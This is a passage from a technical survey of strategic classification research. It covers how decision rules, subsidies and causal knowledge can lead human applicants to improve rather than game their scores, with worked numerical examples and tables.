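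- If *p* is 1, no monotone rule works. By studying all the time, A gets 4 on the test and 1 on homework, and B gets 1 and 4. But if A cheats half the time, A gets 2 and 5, which is better than B's honest result on both counts. The teacher must therefore give A's honest result a higher grade than B's, or A will cheat. By the same argument, the teacher must give B's honest result a higher grade than A's.

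Alon and colleagues turn this last argument into a general test. They say one agent can imitate another if, by misbehaving, it can do at least as well on every feature as the other does honestly. The rule must then score the first agent's honest result at least as high as the second's, and strictly higher if the imitation would be better on every feature. A suitable rule exists exactly when these requirements do not form a contradictory cycle. The rule then ranks agents by whom they can imitate and rewards them in that order.

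Linear rules, which score agents by a weighted sum of their features, can do far worse than other monotone rules when agents differ. Alon and colleagues construct groups of any size in which a linear rule can make only one agent behave well, while a nonlinear monotone rule succeeds with all. But finding the monotone rule that works for the most agents is NP-complete even with two features, so no efficient method exists if P ≠ NP. For linear rules, an efficient method does exist when the number of features is fixed.

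### The most improvement from a population

Agents can also differ in where they start. In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) consider a planner who wants to maximize average quality after everyone has responded, and does not care whether the rule classifies people accurately. True quality is a weighted sum of many features, and the planner observes only some of them. Effort spent on a feature with no weight in true quality is wasted.

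The best rule depends on whether the reward is gradual or all-or-nothing. If the reward rises steadily with the score, as when an insurer lowers a driver's premium for each sign of safer driving, the planner should weight each visible feature in proportion to its effect on true quality. The planner does not need to know where people start.

Only people who start close enough to a threshold to reach it will respond to it. The planner therefore has to consider how many people can reach it and how far they would move, as well as how useful each step is. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with two visible features that matter equally. Everyone has the same value of the first feature, but people differ widely in the second. Everyone may be able to reach a threshold on the first feature alone, while only a few can reach one that weights both features equally. If the second feature's range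 is 20 times the distance people are willing to move, equal weights achieve at most a twentieth of the improvement that a threshold on the first feature can.

Raising average quality is also a different aim from increasing the number of qualified people. Suppose agents in the worked example can only improve, and their attributes are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Any threshold from 2.5 to 10 then leads a quarter of the population to improve by an average of 1.25 points. All these thresholds therefore raise average quality by about 0.31 points per person, but they differ in how many people become qualified.

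### One score and cheaper gaming

If agents in the worked example can choose freely between improving and gaming, none will improve, whatever the threshold. An agent who starts at *x* needs *τ* − *x* more points to pass, and each point takes 0.8 units of effort by improving or 0.5 by gaming. Replacing a point of improvement with a point of gaming therefore saves 0.3 units of effort and leaves the agent's score unchanged. A more complicated rule that also depended only on the score would not help, because gaming can produce any score that improvement can, with less effort.

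The agents therefore behave as if they could only game, and the most accurate threshold is again 9. The same half of the population is qualified afterwards as before.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, the substitutability of improvement is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, if we measure effort by its cost. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove a general version for any number of actions and features in *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems*. If the agent can replace every improvement action with something that costs less and raises the features at least as much, no decision rule can induce improvement. Huang and colleagues describe this as a fundamental challenge for models in which agents act once, which the decision maker cannot overcome without outside instruments such as subsidies.

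The obstacle depends on having a single score that both actions raise equally. If a unit of improvement raised the score by more than 1.6 points, passing by improvement would take less effort than passing by gaming, even at 0.8 units of effort per unit of improvement. A second test could have a similar effect. Suppose agents had to game each test separately, at 0.5 units of effort per point. Raising both scores by a point would then take 1 unit of effort through gaming but only 0.8 through improvement. If the decision maker set a threshold for the sum of the two scores, agents would improve, for the same reason that Kleinberg and Raghavan's student studies.

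The argument also depends on each point taking as much effort as the last. If the first point of improvement took only 0.4 units of effort, agents would make that improvement before they started to game. The argument also depends on agents acting only once. Harris and colleagues later extended Kleinberg and Raghavan's model so that improvement carries over to future rounds but gaming does not, which allows the decision maker to induce more kinds of useful effort.

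### Paying part of the cost

Jin and colleagues keep the single round and change the costs instead. In their model, whoever sets the decision rule can also offer a discount on particular actions, for example by making tutoring cheaper. Agents put their effort into the action that raises their score most per unit of cost. A discount therefore works if it makes improvement at least as good value as gaming. Let *c*<sub>i</sub> and *c*<sub>g</sub> be the unit costs of improvement and gaming, and let *s*<sub>i</sub> and *s*<sub>g</sub> be the points that one unit of each adds to the score. The smallest discount that works is

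*c*<sub>i</sub> − (*s*<sub>i</sub>/*s*<sub>g</sub>) × *c*<sub>g</sub>.

In the worked example, both actions add one point per unit, so the discount is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 per point. At exactly 0.3, the agent is indifferent between improving and gaming. Jin and colleagues assume that indifferent agents improve unless the designer recommends otherwise. Without that assumption, the discount has to be slightly more than 0.3.

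The decision maker also has to lower the threshold. With the discount, agents pay 0.5 per point of improvement and will improve by up to 4 points. If the threshold stays at 9, only agents who start between 5 and 9 respond, and the decision maker pays for further improvement by people who are already qualified. If the threshold falls to 5, the money goes to agents who start between 1 and 5, and all of them become qualified. The table shows the results when attributes are spread evenly from 0 to 10.

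| Threshold | Discount per point | Share qualified afterwards | Share of wrong decisions | Subsidy per person in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | none | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 50% | 0% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 90% | 0% | 0.24 |

Agents spend an average of 0.4 units of effort per person in the population in all four cases. All of that effort goes into gaming without the discount and into improvement with it.

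A decision maker who cared only about accuracy would still not pay for this subsidy, because a threshold of 9 makes no errors and needs no subsidy. The subsidy is worthwhile only if the decision maker benefits from having more qualified people, as a bank benefits from having more good borrowers. Each newly qualified agent costs 0.6 on average, but one who starts at 1 costs 1.2. In Jin and colleagues' model, the decision maker does value only accuracy, minus the cost of the subsidy. It can still gain by paying, because an agent's attribute determines only the probability of a good outcome, and improvement can make accepted agents' outcomes more certain under a given rule. When that probability rises slowly at first and then faster, as it often does in the lower part of the American credit score range, the best agents to subsidise are those already close to the threshold.

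Subsidies of this kind can increase inequality. Jin and colleagues prove that when two groups start with the same attributes but one faces higher costs, a decision maker who maximises its own benefit will choose subsidies that widen the gap in how much the groups improve. They also consider a third party, such as a government, that runs the subsidy and charges the decision maker for the better results. The third party can aim to raise overall quality or to reduce the gaps between groups. Whenever a subsidy would leave the decision maker better off, the third party can design one that covers its own costs.

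### What the decision maker must be able to see

A subsidy has to go to people who improve without going to people who game. Suppose the bank in the worked example paid 0.3 for every point an applicant's score rose. Improvement would then cost the applicant 0.5 per point and gaming would cost 0.2, so gaming would still be cheaper by 0.3. A payment that depends only on the score cannot change which action is cheaper, so the bank has to pay for the improvement itself.

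To subsidise improvement, the bank needs some record of it, such as a receipt for a money-management course, but does not need to observe gaming or the applicant's starting attribute. Such records are imperfect, because people can enrol and learn nothing. Jin and colleagues give tutoring and exam preparation as examples of actions to subsidise, and exam preparation may teach the subject or only the test. A discount on the fee is probably safer than a cash payment, because someone who enrols only for show still pays the rest.

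The decision maker also needs to know the costs of both actions. Jin and colleagues assume everyone knows how each action affects attributes and features. Suppose the bank believes gaming costs 0.5 per point when it actually costs 0.4. It offers a discount of 0.3 and lowers the threshold to 5. Gaming is still cheaper than improvement, so nobody takes the discount, and applicants can fake up to 5 points. Every unqualified applicant passes, and half of all decisions are wrong.

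A decision maker that can verify improvement may not need to pay for it. Kleinberg and Raghavan remark that an evaluator who could fully observe people's effort could reward the actions it wants. In the worked example, the bank could give 0.6 points of extra credit for each verified point of improvement. A point of improvement would then count for 1.6 points at a cost of 0.8, which is the same number of points per unit of cost as gaming. If applicants again choose improvement when the two are equally good, a threshold of 6.5 makes no errors. The 75% of the population who start at 2.5 or above pass and are qualified afterwards. With the subsidy of 0.3 instead, the figure is 90%, because the subsidy also lowers the cost of improvement, so people who start lower can become qualified.

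## The causal definition of improvement, and what it demands, 2019 to 2026

A bank that subsidises a money-management course assumes the course makes people better borrowers. If careful people are just more likely to enrol, the subsidy does not improve repayment, but past records may show the same correlation either way. Miller and colleagues defined improvement in terms of cause and effect, and showed that designing incentives for improvement requires causal knowledge. Later researchers have studied how a decision maker can get that knowledge, and what a rule gains and loses by using only causal features.

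### Improvement as an effect on the label

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value. The change passes along the arrows to that variable's effects, but not to its causes.

Miller and colleagues treat an agent's response to a rule as an intervention on the agent's features. In their example, a software company looks at how much job applicants contribute to open-source projects. If writing such code makes people better engineers, an applicant who contributes more to impress the company also becomes more skilled. But if the causation runs only from skill to contributions, extra contributions change only the company's prediction.

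The improvement that a rule *f* produces is the average change in the label *Y*:

*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after agents respond to *f*] − E[*Y*].

The first term is the counterfactual label that agents with given starting features would have if they changed those features in response to the rule. Miller and colleagues say a rule incentivises improvement if *I*(*f*) is positive, and gaming otherwise. Because *I*(*f*) is an average, a rule can count as incentivising improvement even if many people game it.

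A feature is causal if changing it affects the label, and spurious if it correlates with the label but changing it does not affect the label. A rule that uses only spurious features can still lead people to improve. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the rule rewards a consequence of the label, but people find it easier to change both that feature and a cause of the label than to change the feature alone.

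The score in the worked example is also a spurious feature, because it reflects the attribute but does not affect whether the agent is qualified. The only reason a rule based on the score produces no improvement there is that gaming costs agents less than improving. Whether a rule produces improvement therefore depends on agents' costs as well as on the causal graph.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

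Suppose a procedure takes data about a population and the cost of every action, and always finds a rule that incentivises improvement if one exists. Miller and colleagues prove that a designer could use this procedure to find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph.

1. Take two variables with a direct link of unknown direction, such as contributions and skill.
2. Treat skill as the label. Set the costs so that agents can change their contributions for free but find any other change too expensive.
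3. Run the procedure. If it finds a rule, changing contributions must raise skill, so the arrow runs from contributions to skill. If it finds none, the arrow runs from skill to contributions, because changing an effect cannot alter its cause.
4. Repeat this for every linked pair.

The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change in the cause raises the average value of the effect. Miller and colleagues show that this holds in a large class of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. The assumption can fail if, for example, a cause makes the effect more variable without changing its average.

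Data that only show how variables occur together generally cannot determine which variables cause which. A procedure that always found good incentives would determine this, so it would need causal knowledge from another source. Kleinberg and Raghavan's evaluator, for example, already knows which kinds of effort are useful. Some earlier models assume a cost function under which an action costs more the more it raises a person's true quality. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a function from data also requires knowing which features are causal.

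Miller and colleagues argue that attempts to design good incentives without causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed, not that the design problem is computationally hard. Experiments can provide the missing causal knowledge, and a decision maker can run them by changing the rule.

### Using the rule as an experiment

*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) studies decisions that vary by degree, such as the price of car insurance. It models the outcome as a weighted sum of features plus noise. The decision maker may see only some of the features, and a single action can change several at once, including hidden ones.

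"Causal Strategic Linear Regression" distinguishes three aims: improving people's outcomes, predicting those outcomes accurately after people respond, and estimating the true effect of each feature. If the decision maker can see every feature, the same weights on them serve all three aims. If some features are hidden, the aims can conflict, as when an insurer cannot observe how defensively people drive.

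| | Owns a car | Drives a minivan | Has a motorcycle licence | Drives defensively (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the feature on safety | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change from buying a new car | +1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Change from learning to ride a motorcycle | 0 | 0 | +1 | −2 |

People who buy a new car drive more carefully to protect it. People who learn to ride a motorcycle understand motorcyclists better, which makes them safer, but they also become more reckless. Minivan drivers are often careful parents, so driving a minivan predicts safety without causing it.

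An insurer who wants accurate predictions may therefore find the minivan useful, while one who wants to estimate true effects should give weight to the licence. To make people safer, the insurer should reward car ownership. Owning a car has no direct effect on safety, but buying one raises safety by 2, whereas getting the licence adds 1 and takes away 2. Rewarding a causal feature can thus make outcomes worse if the action that raises it also changes something hidden.

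The insurer can find the weights that most improve outcomes without knowing any of these effects. It offers one group no reward and each other group a reward for a single feature, then compares the groups' average outcomes. In the example, rewards for car ownership, minivans and licences would change average safety by 2, 0 and −1. Shavit and colleagues prove that the best weights are proportional to these changes, so the insurer should reward car ownership and charge licence holders more. The proof assumes that the cost of an action rises with the square of the effort.

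Accurate prediction is harder because the rule must both fit people as they were and predict how their responses will change their outcomes. Shavit and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the rule that best fits the original population overestimates the benefit of those responses. Their method can estimate the true effects only if every feature is visible.

Such experiments make decisions less accurate while they run, and the decision maker has to wait for the outcomes. Shavit and colleagues therefore think their methods suit short-term creditworthiness better than long-term professional success. They also assume that new people arrive in every round, so nobody carries the effects of one rule into the next.

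### Learning from routine retraining

A decision maker may also learn which features matter by regularly updating the rule. Bechavod and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts applicants' success from their school grades and the make of car their parents drive to the visit day. If the university gives weight to cars, families rent expensive ones, the link between cars and success weakens, and the university gives cars less weight in its next formula. If it gives weight to grades, applicants study more and do better at university, so grades keep their weight.

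In the model, the decision maker periodically fits a new rule by least squares, choosing the weights that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors on all the data so far. Bechavod and colleagues prove that these weights approach the true effects of features that enough people have changed. The weight on a feature that nobody changes can stay wrong. Suppose everyone starts with zero on two features, which are equally hard to change and have true effects of 1 and 2. If the initial rule favours the first feature, everyone changes only that one. The second stays at zero for everyone, so any weight on it fits the data equally well. A common convention picks the smallest weight, which is zero, so nobody ever changes the second feature.

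To avoid this, Bechavod and colleagues choose a solution that fits equally well but gives a large weight to a feature people have not yet changed. After enough updates, people will have changed every feature. However, the university might have to reward expensive cars heavily for a while to find out that they do not matter.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The outcome is a weighted sum of the observed features plus noise that averages zero whatever those features are. This excludes a hidden factor that affects both the features and the outcome.
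- Each person changes only the feature that raises their score most per unit of cost, and this does not alter their other features.
- The decision maker sees everyone's outcome after they respond.
- People really change their features and do not fake them.

The last assumption is especially restrictive when people can both improve and game. Applicants can raise their grades by studying or by cheating, and Bechavod and colleagues acknowledge that cheating would not help the university discover that grades matter. In the worked example, every agent who responds chooses gaming, so the bank could never learn from their responses that raising the attribute makes people qualified.

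Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, also use people's responses to recover causal effects. They treat the published rules as instrumental variables. A rule change leads people to change their features but affects outcomes only through those features, so it can help separate causes from correlations.

### Predicting labels that people can change

Even a decision maker who cares only about accuracy needs causal knowledge, because people's responses can change the labels the rule is meant to predict. In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) show that the effect of these responses depends on which features the rule uses.

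If a rule uses only spurious features, people change their features but keep their labels, so a given feature value no longer predicts the label as it did before. If a rule uses only causal features, and these are independent of any hidden causes, people who move to a new value have the same chance of a good outcome as those who started there. The relationship between features and labels then stays the same, but people may move to values for which the decision maker has little data.

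Horowitz and Rosenfeld's learning method uses both kinds of feature, and the decision maker has to specify which are causal. It works as follows.

1. Use data from before anyone responds to fit a model that predicts people's labels. The spurious features serve as clues to hidden causes.
2. Calculate how each person in the data would respond to a candidate decision rule. Predict their new label from their new causal features and their *original* spurious features, since changing a spurious feature does not change the hidden causes. Choose the rule whose decisions best match the predicted labels.
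3. Publish the rule and collect data on new people, who have already responded to it.
4. Estimate what these people's spurious features were before they responded. Add the corrected data to the rest, refit the label model and return to step 2.

The method can also favour rules that lead people towards feature values where data is scarce, to improve the label model there. In one artificial test, this exploration raised accuracy to 100%, while rules that ignored changes in labels reached 50%.

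Horowitz and Rosenfeld also tested the method on detecting fraud in card payments and spam in social-network accounts. They used features from real data, but simulated people's responses and generated the labels with models fitted to the data. The table compares their method, with exploration, to two simpler classifiers. Welfare is the average value of the decision to the agent (+1 or −1) minus the cost of responding.

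| | Ordinary classifier | Classifier that expects only gaming | Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, card fraud | 66.7% | 78.4% | 87.8% |
| Net gain in positive labels, card fraud | 0.3% | 0.8% | 12.2% |
| Welfare, card fraud | 0.25 | −0.16 | −0.65 |
| Accuracy, spam | 75.4% | 84.0% | 92.7% |
| Net gain in positive labels, spam | 0.4% | −7.2% | 3.1% |

In the spam test, one causal feature was designed to be helpful up to a point and harmful beyond it. The classifier built to handle only gaming led people past that point, which changed the labels of 7.2% of them from positive to negative. Its accuracy would have been 91.2% if labels had stayed fixed, as its designers assume.

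In the fraud test, the new method led more people to improve but lowered agents' measured welfare. The welfare measure counts the effort of improving but no benefit beyond the decision itself. The application is also artificial, since changing a fraudulent payment's features does not make it honest. The tests therefore show that the method works when its causal assumptions hold, but not how often they hold.

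A more accurate rule does not always lead more people to improve. Horowitz and Rosenfeld construct a case in which the rule that leads the most people to improve also leads others to respond who cannot improve enough, and wrongly accepts them. The most accurate rule in this case makes no errors because it gives neither group a reason to respond.

### Why a demanding causal rule can make no errors

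Góis and colleagues ask when a decision maker should ignore spurious features altogether. In their causal graph, a causal feature directly affects the label, and a hidden factor affects both the label and a spurious feature. For example, income may affect whether someone repays a loan, while education may predict repayment only because socioeconomic status affects both. Applicants can change their income or education, but not the hidden factor.

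They illustrate the model with a small numerical example:

- The hidden factor *u* is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- The causal feature *c* is spread evenly from −1 to 1.
- The spurious feature *s* is spread evenly from −1 to 1 if *u* is 0, and from 0 to 2 if *u* is 1.
- An agent is qualified if *c* + 0.5*u* is at least 0.

Agents with *u* = 1 are therefore qualified if *c* is at least −0.5, and the others only if *c* is at least 0. In the range between these values, which Góis and colleagues call the ambiguous region, *c* alone does not determine whether someone is qualified.

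If nobody responds to the rule, the spurious feature *s* is useful. The best rule based on *c* alone misclassifies 12.5% of people. Using *s* as well can halve this to 6.25%, because a value of *s* below 0 or above 1 reveals *u*.

Now suppose that acceptance is worth 0.5 to each agent and that changing a feature by 1 costs 1. A rule that accepts everyone whose *c* is at least 0 then makes no errors. Every agent in the ambiguous region moves to 0, where they are qualified whatever their hidden factor. Agents who start below −0.5 remain unqualified, because reaching 0 would cost them more than acceptance is worth. The qualified share of the population rises from 62.5% to 75%.

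Góis and colleagues' Theorem 4.6 generalises this result to any number of causal features. It assumes that the hidden factor and the causal features fully determine the label, and that moving the causal features in a known direction never makes anyone less qualified. It also assumes that the effort a response takes equals the distance moved, and that a limited amount of effort can take anyone from the ambiguous region to the point where everyone is qualified. The decision maker sets the boundary at the far edge of the ambiguous region. Once agents are willing to make enough effort to cross the region at its widest part, the rule makes no errors, because everyone who reaches the boundary is qualified and everyone who was already qualified can reach it with the effort they are willing to make. A strict threshold makes no errors in Attias and colleagues' model for the same reason.

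The rule also keeps working if people become willing to put in more effort, unlike the threshold of 9 in the gaming-only version of the worked example. If people in that version became willing to fake 5 points instead of 4, the threshold would accept unqualified people who start between 4 and 5.

If agents are willing to spend less than the theorem requires, the causal rule may not be best. In the numerical example, it remains the best linear rule as long as acceptance is worth at least one third. Below that, a linear rule that also uses the spurious feature makes fewer errors.

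The demanding rule still imposes a social burden. People with *u* = 1 who start between −0.5 and 0 are already qualified but have to raise *c* to pass. They make up 12.5% of the population and account for half of all effort.

The theorem also requires a feature that people can raise only by improving. Reported income is not such a feature if applicants can falsify it. The bank in the worked example has no such feature, because it sees only a score that people can game. If it could observe the attribute directly, it could ignore the score, and the improvement-only model would apply.

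### Information lost and robustness gained

Sometimes no amount of effort can remove the uncertainty that the hidden factor creates. For this case, Góis and colleagues assume that the features and the hidden factor determine only the probability of a good outcome. They score predictions by cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability predicted for the outcome that occurred, so confident mistakes cause large losses.

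Their decision maker fits a rule to data from before anyone responds to it. They divide the expected loss after people respond into three parts:

- *Incomplete information error* is the extra loss from not seeing the hidden factor, even with the best rule for people's new behaviour.
- *Transfer error* is the extra loss from having fitted the rule to people's old behaviour.
- *Entropy* is the randomness in outcomes that would remain even if the decision maker could see the hidden factor.

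A rule that uses only causal features has no transfer error, because the relationship between those features and the label stays the same when people respond. Its total loss is at most *H*(*U*) + *H*(*Y*|*X*) (Theorem 5.2), where *H* measures uncertainty, *U* is the hidden factor, *Y* the label and *X* the features. If the hidden factor has two possible values, each term is at most 1 bit, so the total loss is at most 2 bits.

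A rule that uses all the features can have a smaller incomplete information error, because spurious features help predict the hidden factor. But its transfer error has no upper limit. Suppose a bank accepts applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 99%, and applicants change a spurious feature until they just reach that level. If their true chance is 50%, the average loss is about 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for an accurate prediction. If the bank raises its requirement to 99.9% and applicants still reach it by gaming, the loss rises to about 5 bits.

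The guarantee for causal rules also requires the hidden factor to be independent of the causal features. Horowitz and Rosenfeld state this condition explicitly for their similar result. Góis and colleagues' loan example may not meet it, because socioeconomic status probably affects income as well as education. Past data would then overstate how much a rise in income improves repayment, and a rule based on income alone would also have transfer error. Theorem 4.6 does not need this condition, because everyone beyond the ambiguous region is qualified whatever the value of their hidden factor.

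In simulations by Góis and colleagues, if spurious features are much easier to change than causal ones, the rule that uses all features does much worse than the causal rule after people respond. If causal features are much easier to change, few people game the spurious ones, which still predict the hidden factor well, so the causal rule does slightly worse.

These tests use synthetic or semi-synthetic data. In the semi-synthetic tests, applicants' incomes and ages come from a public credit data set, but Góis and colleagues simulated the hidden factor and the repayment outcomes. They treat age as the spurious feature and let simulated applicants change it. Real applicants cannot change their age, so gaming would not make age less predictive. The argument for dropping a spurious feature is strongest when people can change it easily and the decision maker cannot predict how much they will.

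Dropping features hurts performance even when the decision maker can retrain. In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's tests, a classifier retrained on causal features alone improved over time, but much less than their method, which used both causal and spurious features. When the decision maker in the tests mistook some causal features for spurious ones, or the reverse, accuracy fell slowly as the number of mistakes grew. Dropping the same features instead made accuracy fall quickly.

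Fairness may be another reason to avoid spurious features. Harris and colleagues show that if people differ in how easily they can change non-causal features, any rule that departs from the true causal weights can be unfair to individuals, and there may be no limit to how unfair it is.

### When agents gain as well

Agents who care only about being accepted are worse off when an institution starts to anticipate their responses. Góis and colleagues prove this in Proposition 6.7 for an institution that cares only about accuracy and can choose from a flexible enough set of rules. The institution sets a stricter rule, so fewer people are accepted, and some of those who still pass have to do more to qualify. The proof assumes that the population includes people at every starting point from which someone could only just manage to respond.

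In the long run, acceptance can harm people who are not qualified. A borrower may lose a home after defaulting, and a student may fail the course. Let *V* be the value of a yes and *L* the later loss to someone who was accepted but unqualified. By Proposition 6.8, agents gain on average from the stricter rule only if

*L* > (*E* + *V* × *A*) / *W*,

where *E* is the average extra effort, *A* is the share of people who lose their acceptance, and *W* is the share who are no longer wrongly accepted. *W* includes people whom the institution now rejects and people who now improve enough to be qualified.

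In the numerical example with *V* = 0.5, the best linear rule for a population that does not respond uses both features. Once people respond, it accepts about 87% of them, including 16% who are unqualified. It accepts the unqualified people because it requires a lower *c* from anyone with a high *s*. The demanding causal rule accepts 75% and makes no errors.

The fall in acceptances lowers agents' average payoff by about 0.061, and their extra effort lowers it by about another 0.007. Dividing the total by the 16% who are no longer wrongly accepted gives a break-even value for *L* of about 0.43. This is below the 0.5 that acceptance is worth, so the population can gain on average from the stricter rule even if a wrong acceptance still leaves the person slightly better off. This is possible because some people who would have been wrongly accepted now improve enough to keep their acceptance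 and avoid the later loss.

Not everyone gains from the stricter rule. About 6% of the population have *u* = 1, start below −0.5 and would have improved enough to qualify under the more lenient rule, but meeting the stricter one would take them too much effort. The stricter rule still leaves more people qualified, 75% rather than 71%, because it leads others to improve further.

Góis and colleagues also simulated institutions that value a good borrower more than a correct refusal. When this preference was moderately strong, both rules accepted more unqualified people. Agents liked this if wrong acceptances did them little harm, but as the harm grew they came to prefer the institution that anticipated their responses. When the institutions' preference was very strong, the two rules were the same, so anticipating responses made no difference to agents.

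## One classifier for agents with both options, 2020 to 2026

A bank that has learned which features affect repayment still has to decide how to use the other features. It loses accuracy if it ignores them, but if it gives them too much weight, applicants game them instead of improving. In a one-round model with a single score, no rule leads anyone to improve if gaming is the easier way to raise the score. But a well-chosen rule can lead people to improve, even when gaming takes less effort, if the decision maker can choose among several criteria or weigh several features, or if gaming can't raise a score enough to reach a high threshold.

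### Choosing which criteria to accept

Ahmadi and colleagues start with a decision maker that has a fixed list of possible criteria, publishes some of them, and accepts anyone who meets at least one. A school, for example, may award the same diploma for several courses of study. Agents meet the published criterion that takes the least effort, if acceptance is worth it, and the decision maker sees only which criterion they have met.

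The model is a graph with agents on the left and criteria on the right. A line joins each agent to every criterion the agent can meet. Each line has a cost and a colour, which is blue if meeting the criterion would make the agent truly qualified and red if not. The decision maker wants as many agents as possible to follow blue lines and none to follow red ones.

Suppose a bank has three applicants and three possible criteria, and a loan is worth 2 to each applicant. The table shows each route's cost and result. A dash means the route costs more than 2.

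| | Old account on credit record | Money-management course | Six months' savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5, stays unqualified | 0.8, becomes qualified | 1.6, becomes qualified |
| Ben | – | 0.9, becomes qualified | 1.1, stays unqualified |
| Cara | – | – | 1.2, becomes qualified |

Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm finds the best set of criteria as follows.

1. Start with every criterion on the list.
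2. Find each agent's cheapest route. If it is red, remove that criterion.
3. Repeat until nobody's cheapest route is red or no criteria remain.

With all three criteria in place, Ana rents an old account and stays unqualified, so the algorithm removes the account-age criterion. Ana and Ben then take the course, Cara saves, and all three people become qualified.

A shorter list is not always safer. If the bank dropped the course as well, Ben would borrow money to show the required savings and remain unqualified.

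The algorithm works because any set of criteria that includes one it removed must have a false positive. When the algorithm removed the first of that set's criteria, its list still contained the whole set, and some agent's easiest route on that list was to game that criterion. The same route is also the agent's easiest in the set, so the set has a false positive too. Every set without gaming therefore lies within the algorithm's final list, and dropping criteria from that list cannot produce more qualified agents.

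The resulting set is best for every agent at once. Anyone who could become qualified without gaming under some set does so under this one, at the lowest cost that any such set allows. This holds even if agents value acceptance differently.

The bank can also learn the set from a sample of applicants. If it knows each sampled applicant's routes, costs and outcomes, the formula in Ahmadi and colleagues gives a sample size of 199 for ten possible criteria. With 95% probability, the share of true positives falls at most 5 percentage points short of the best possible without gaming, and false positives make up at most 5% of the population. More realistically, the bank sees only which criterion each applicant met and whether they turned out to be qualified. In that case, it can publish the full list, remove any criterion that someone games, and try again with new applicants. This takes at most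 about 1,060 applicants, but the bank has to wait for their loans to succeed or fail before each change.

### Where the problem becomes hard

The algorithm depends on the ban on false positives. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best set of criteria is NP-hard if the bank tolerates a fixed number of bad loans, so no efficient method exists if P ≠ NP. Suppose each criterion attracts one applicant of its own who games it and a group of applicants who improve to meet it, and these groups can overlap. A bank that tolerates ten bad loans must then find the ten criteria whose groups together contain the most people, which is a standard covering problem known to be hard.

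The problem is also NP-hard if the bank can invent any criteria instead of choosing from a list. Even deciding whether some set of criteria would make every agent qualified is then hard. The problem becomes manageable again if the bank must use a weighted sum of features with a threshold. For this case, Ahmadi and colleagues give an efficient method for testing whether a rule exists that accepts everyone who is already qualified, leads everyone who can improve enough to do so, and rejects the rest.

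### How much weight to give a feature that people can game

In Ahmadi and colleagues' linear model, a weighted sum of features determines who is truly qualified. Agents can improve some features but only game the others. Features that can only be gamed still count towards true quality, but only at their original values.

Suppose the bank in the worked example now sees two features, an applicant's savings and the length of their credit history. An applicant is qualified if their savings and the history they really have add up to at least 5. Adding a point of savings costs 0.8 and counts as improvement. Adding a point of history costs 0.5, because applicants can rent it, and counts as gaming. A loan is worth 2.

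Agents again choose the feature that raises their score most per unit of cost. If the bank gives savings a weight of 1 and history a weight of *w*, one unit of cost buys 1/0.8 = 1.25 points of score through savings and *w*/0.5 through history. Agents therefore improve if

*w*/0.5 ≤ 1/0.8, or *w* ≤ 0.625.

At exactly 0.625 the two are equally good value, and Ahmadi and colleagues assume that agents then improve.

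The true weights are equal, so the bank cannot use them without causing gaming. It could keep them and raise the threshold from 5 to 9, as in the gaming-only model. That rule would be accurate but, as Ahmadi and colleagues note, it would not lead anyone new to become qualified. The table compares it with rules that give history less weight, when savings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and history is spread evenly and independently from 0 to 4.

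| Rule for a yes | How people respond | Share qualified afterwards | Share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| savings + history at least 5 | gaming | 70.0% | 28.8% |
| savings + history at least 9 | gaming | 70.0% | 0% |
| savings alone at least 5 | improvement | 77.8% | 2.8% |
| savings + 0.625 × history at least 5 | improvement | 87.5% | 0% |

The last rule makes no errors and leads 17.5% of the population to become qualified. People who were qualified from the start also pass at a much lower average cost, 0.04 compared with 0.57 under the raised threshold.

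Ignoring history altogether does worse, because an applicant's original history is evidence of their quality. With two features, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the best linear rule that encourages improvement gives the gaming feature the largest weight it can have without causing gaming. By their measure of success, true positives minus false positives, the last rule in the table is the best linear rule for this population. It still misses 4.7% of people, who could have become qualified but have too little savings to reach the threshold when history counts for less.

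Choosing the largest possible weight is risky if the bank is unsure about costs. If a point of history costs 0.45, a weight of 0.625 makes gaming better value than improving for everyone, so nobody improves and about 20% of decisions are wrong. A weight of 0.5 would still work if gaming cost as little as 0.4, and would leave 85% of people qualified with no errors. In this example, the wide margin of safety lowers the share of qualified people by only 2.5 percentage points.

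*Learning to Incentivize Improvements from Strategic Agents* (Chen, Wang and Liu, 2023) also looks for linear rules that encourage improvement. As in Ahmadi and colleagues' model, the analyst specifies in advance which changes are improvements. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that Chen, Wang and Liu also treat the effect of an improvement on qualification as certain.

### Between the naive threshold and the gaming-only threshold

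Shrivastava and colleagues model each person as having a probability of a good outcome that rises with a weighted sum of their features, without sorting the features into two kinds. When someone raises a feature, their probability becomes that of people who already had the higher value. The same response may therefore turn a bad outcome into a good one for one person but not for another.

For a single feature, Shrivastava and colleagues order the best thresholds if nobody responds (naive), if responses can change labels (joint) and if people can only game (gaming-only) as follows:

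naive ≤ joint ≤ gaming-only.

Let *q*(*x*) be the probability of a good outcome at feature value *x*, and let *r* be the furthest anyone will move. When the two kinds of error are equally bad, the naive threshold is where *q* is one half, and the gaming-only threshold is *r* higher.

If a threshold *τ* rises very slightly, people who start at *τ* − *r* give up. The rule used to accept them at *τ* and was wrong with probability 1 − *q*(*τ*). It now rejects them at their starting point and is wrong with probability *q*(*τ* − *r*). Everyone else who responds moves a little further, so the rule is less often wrong about them.

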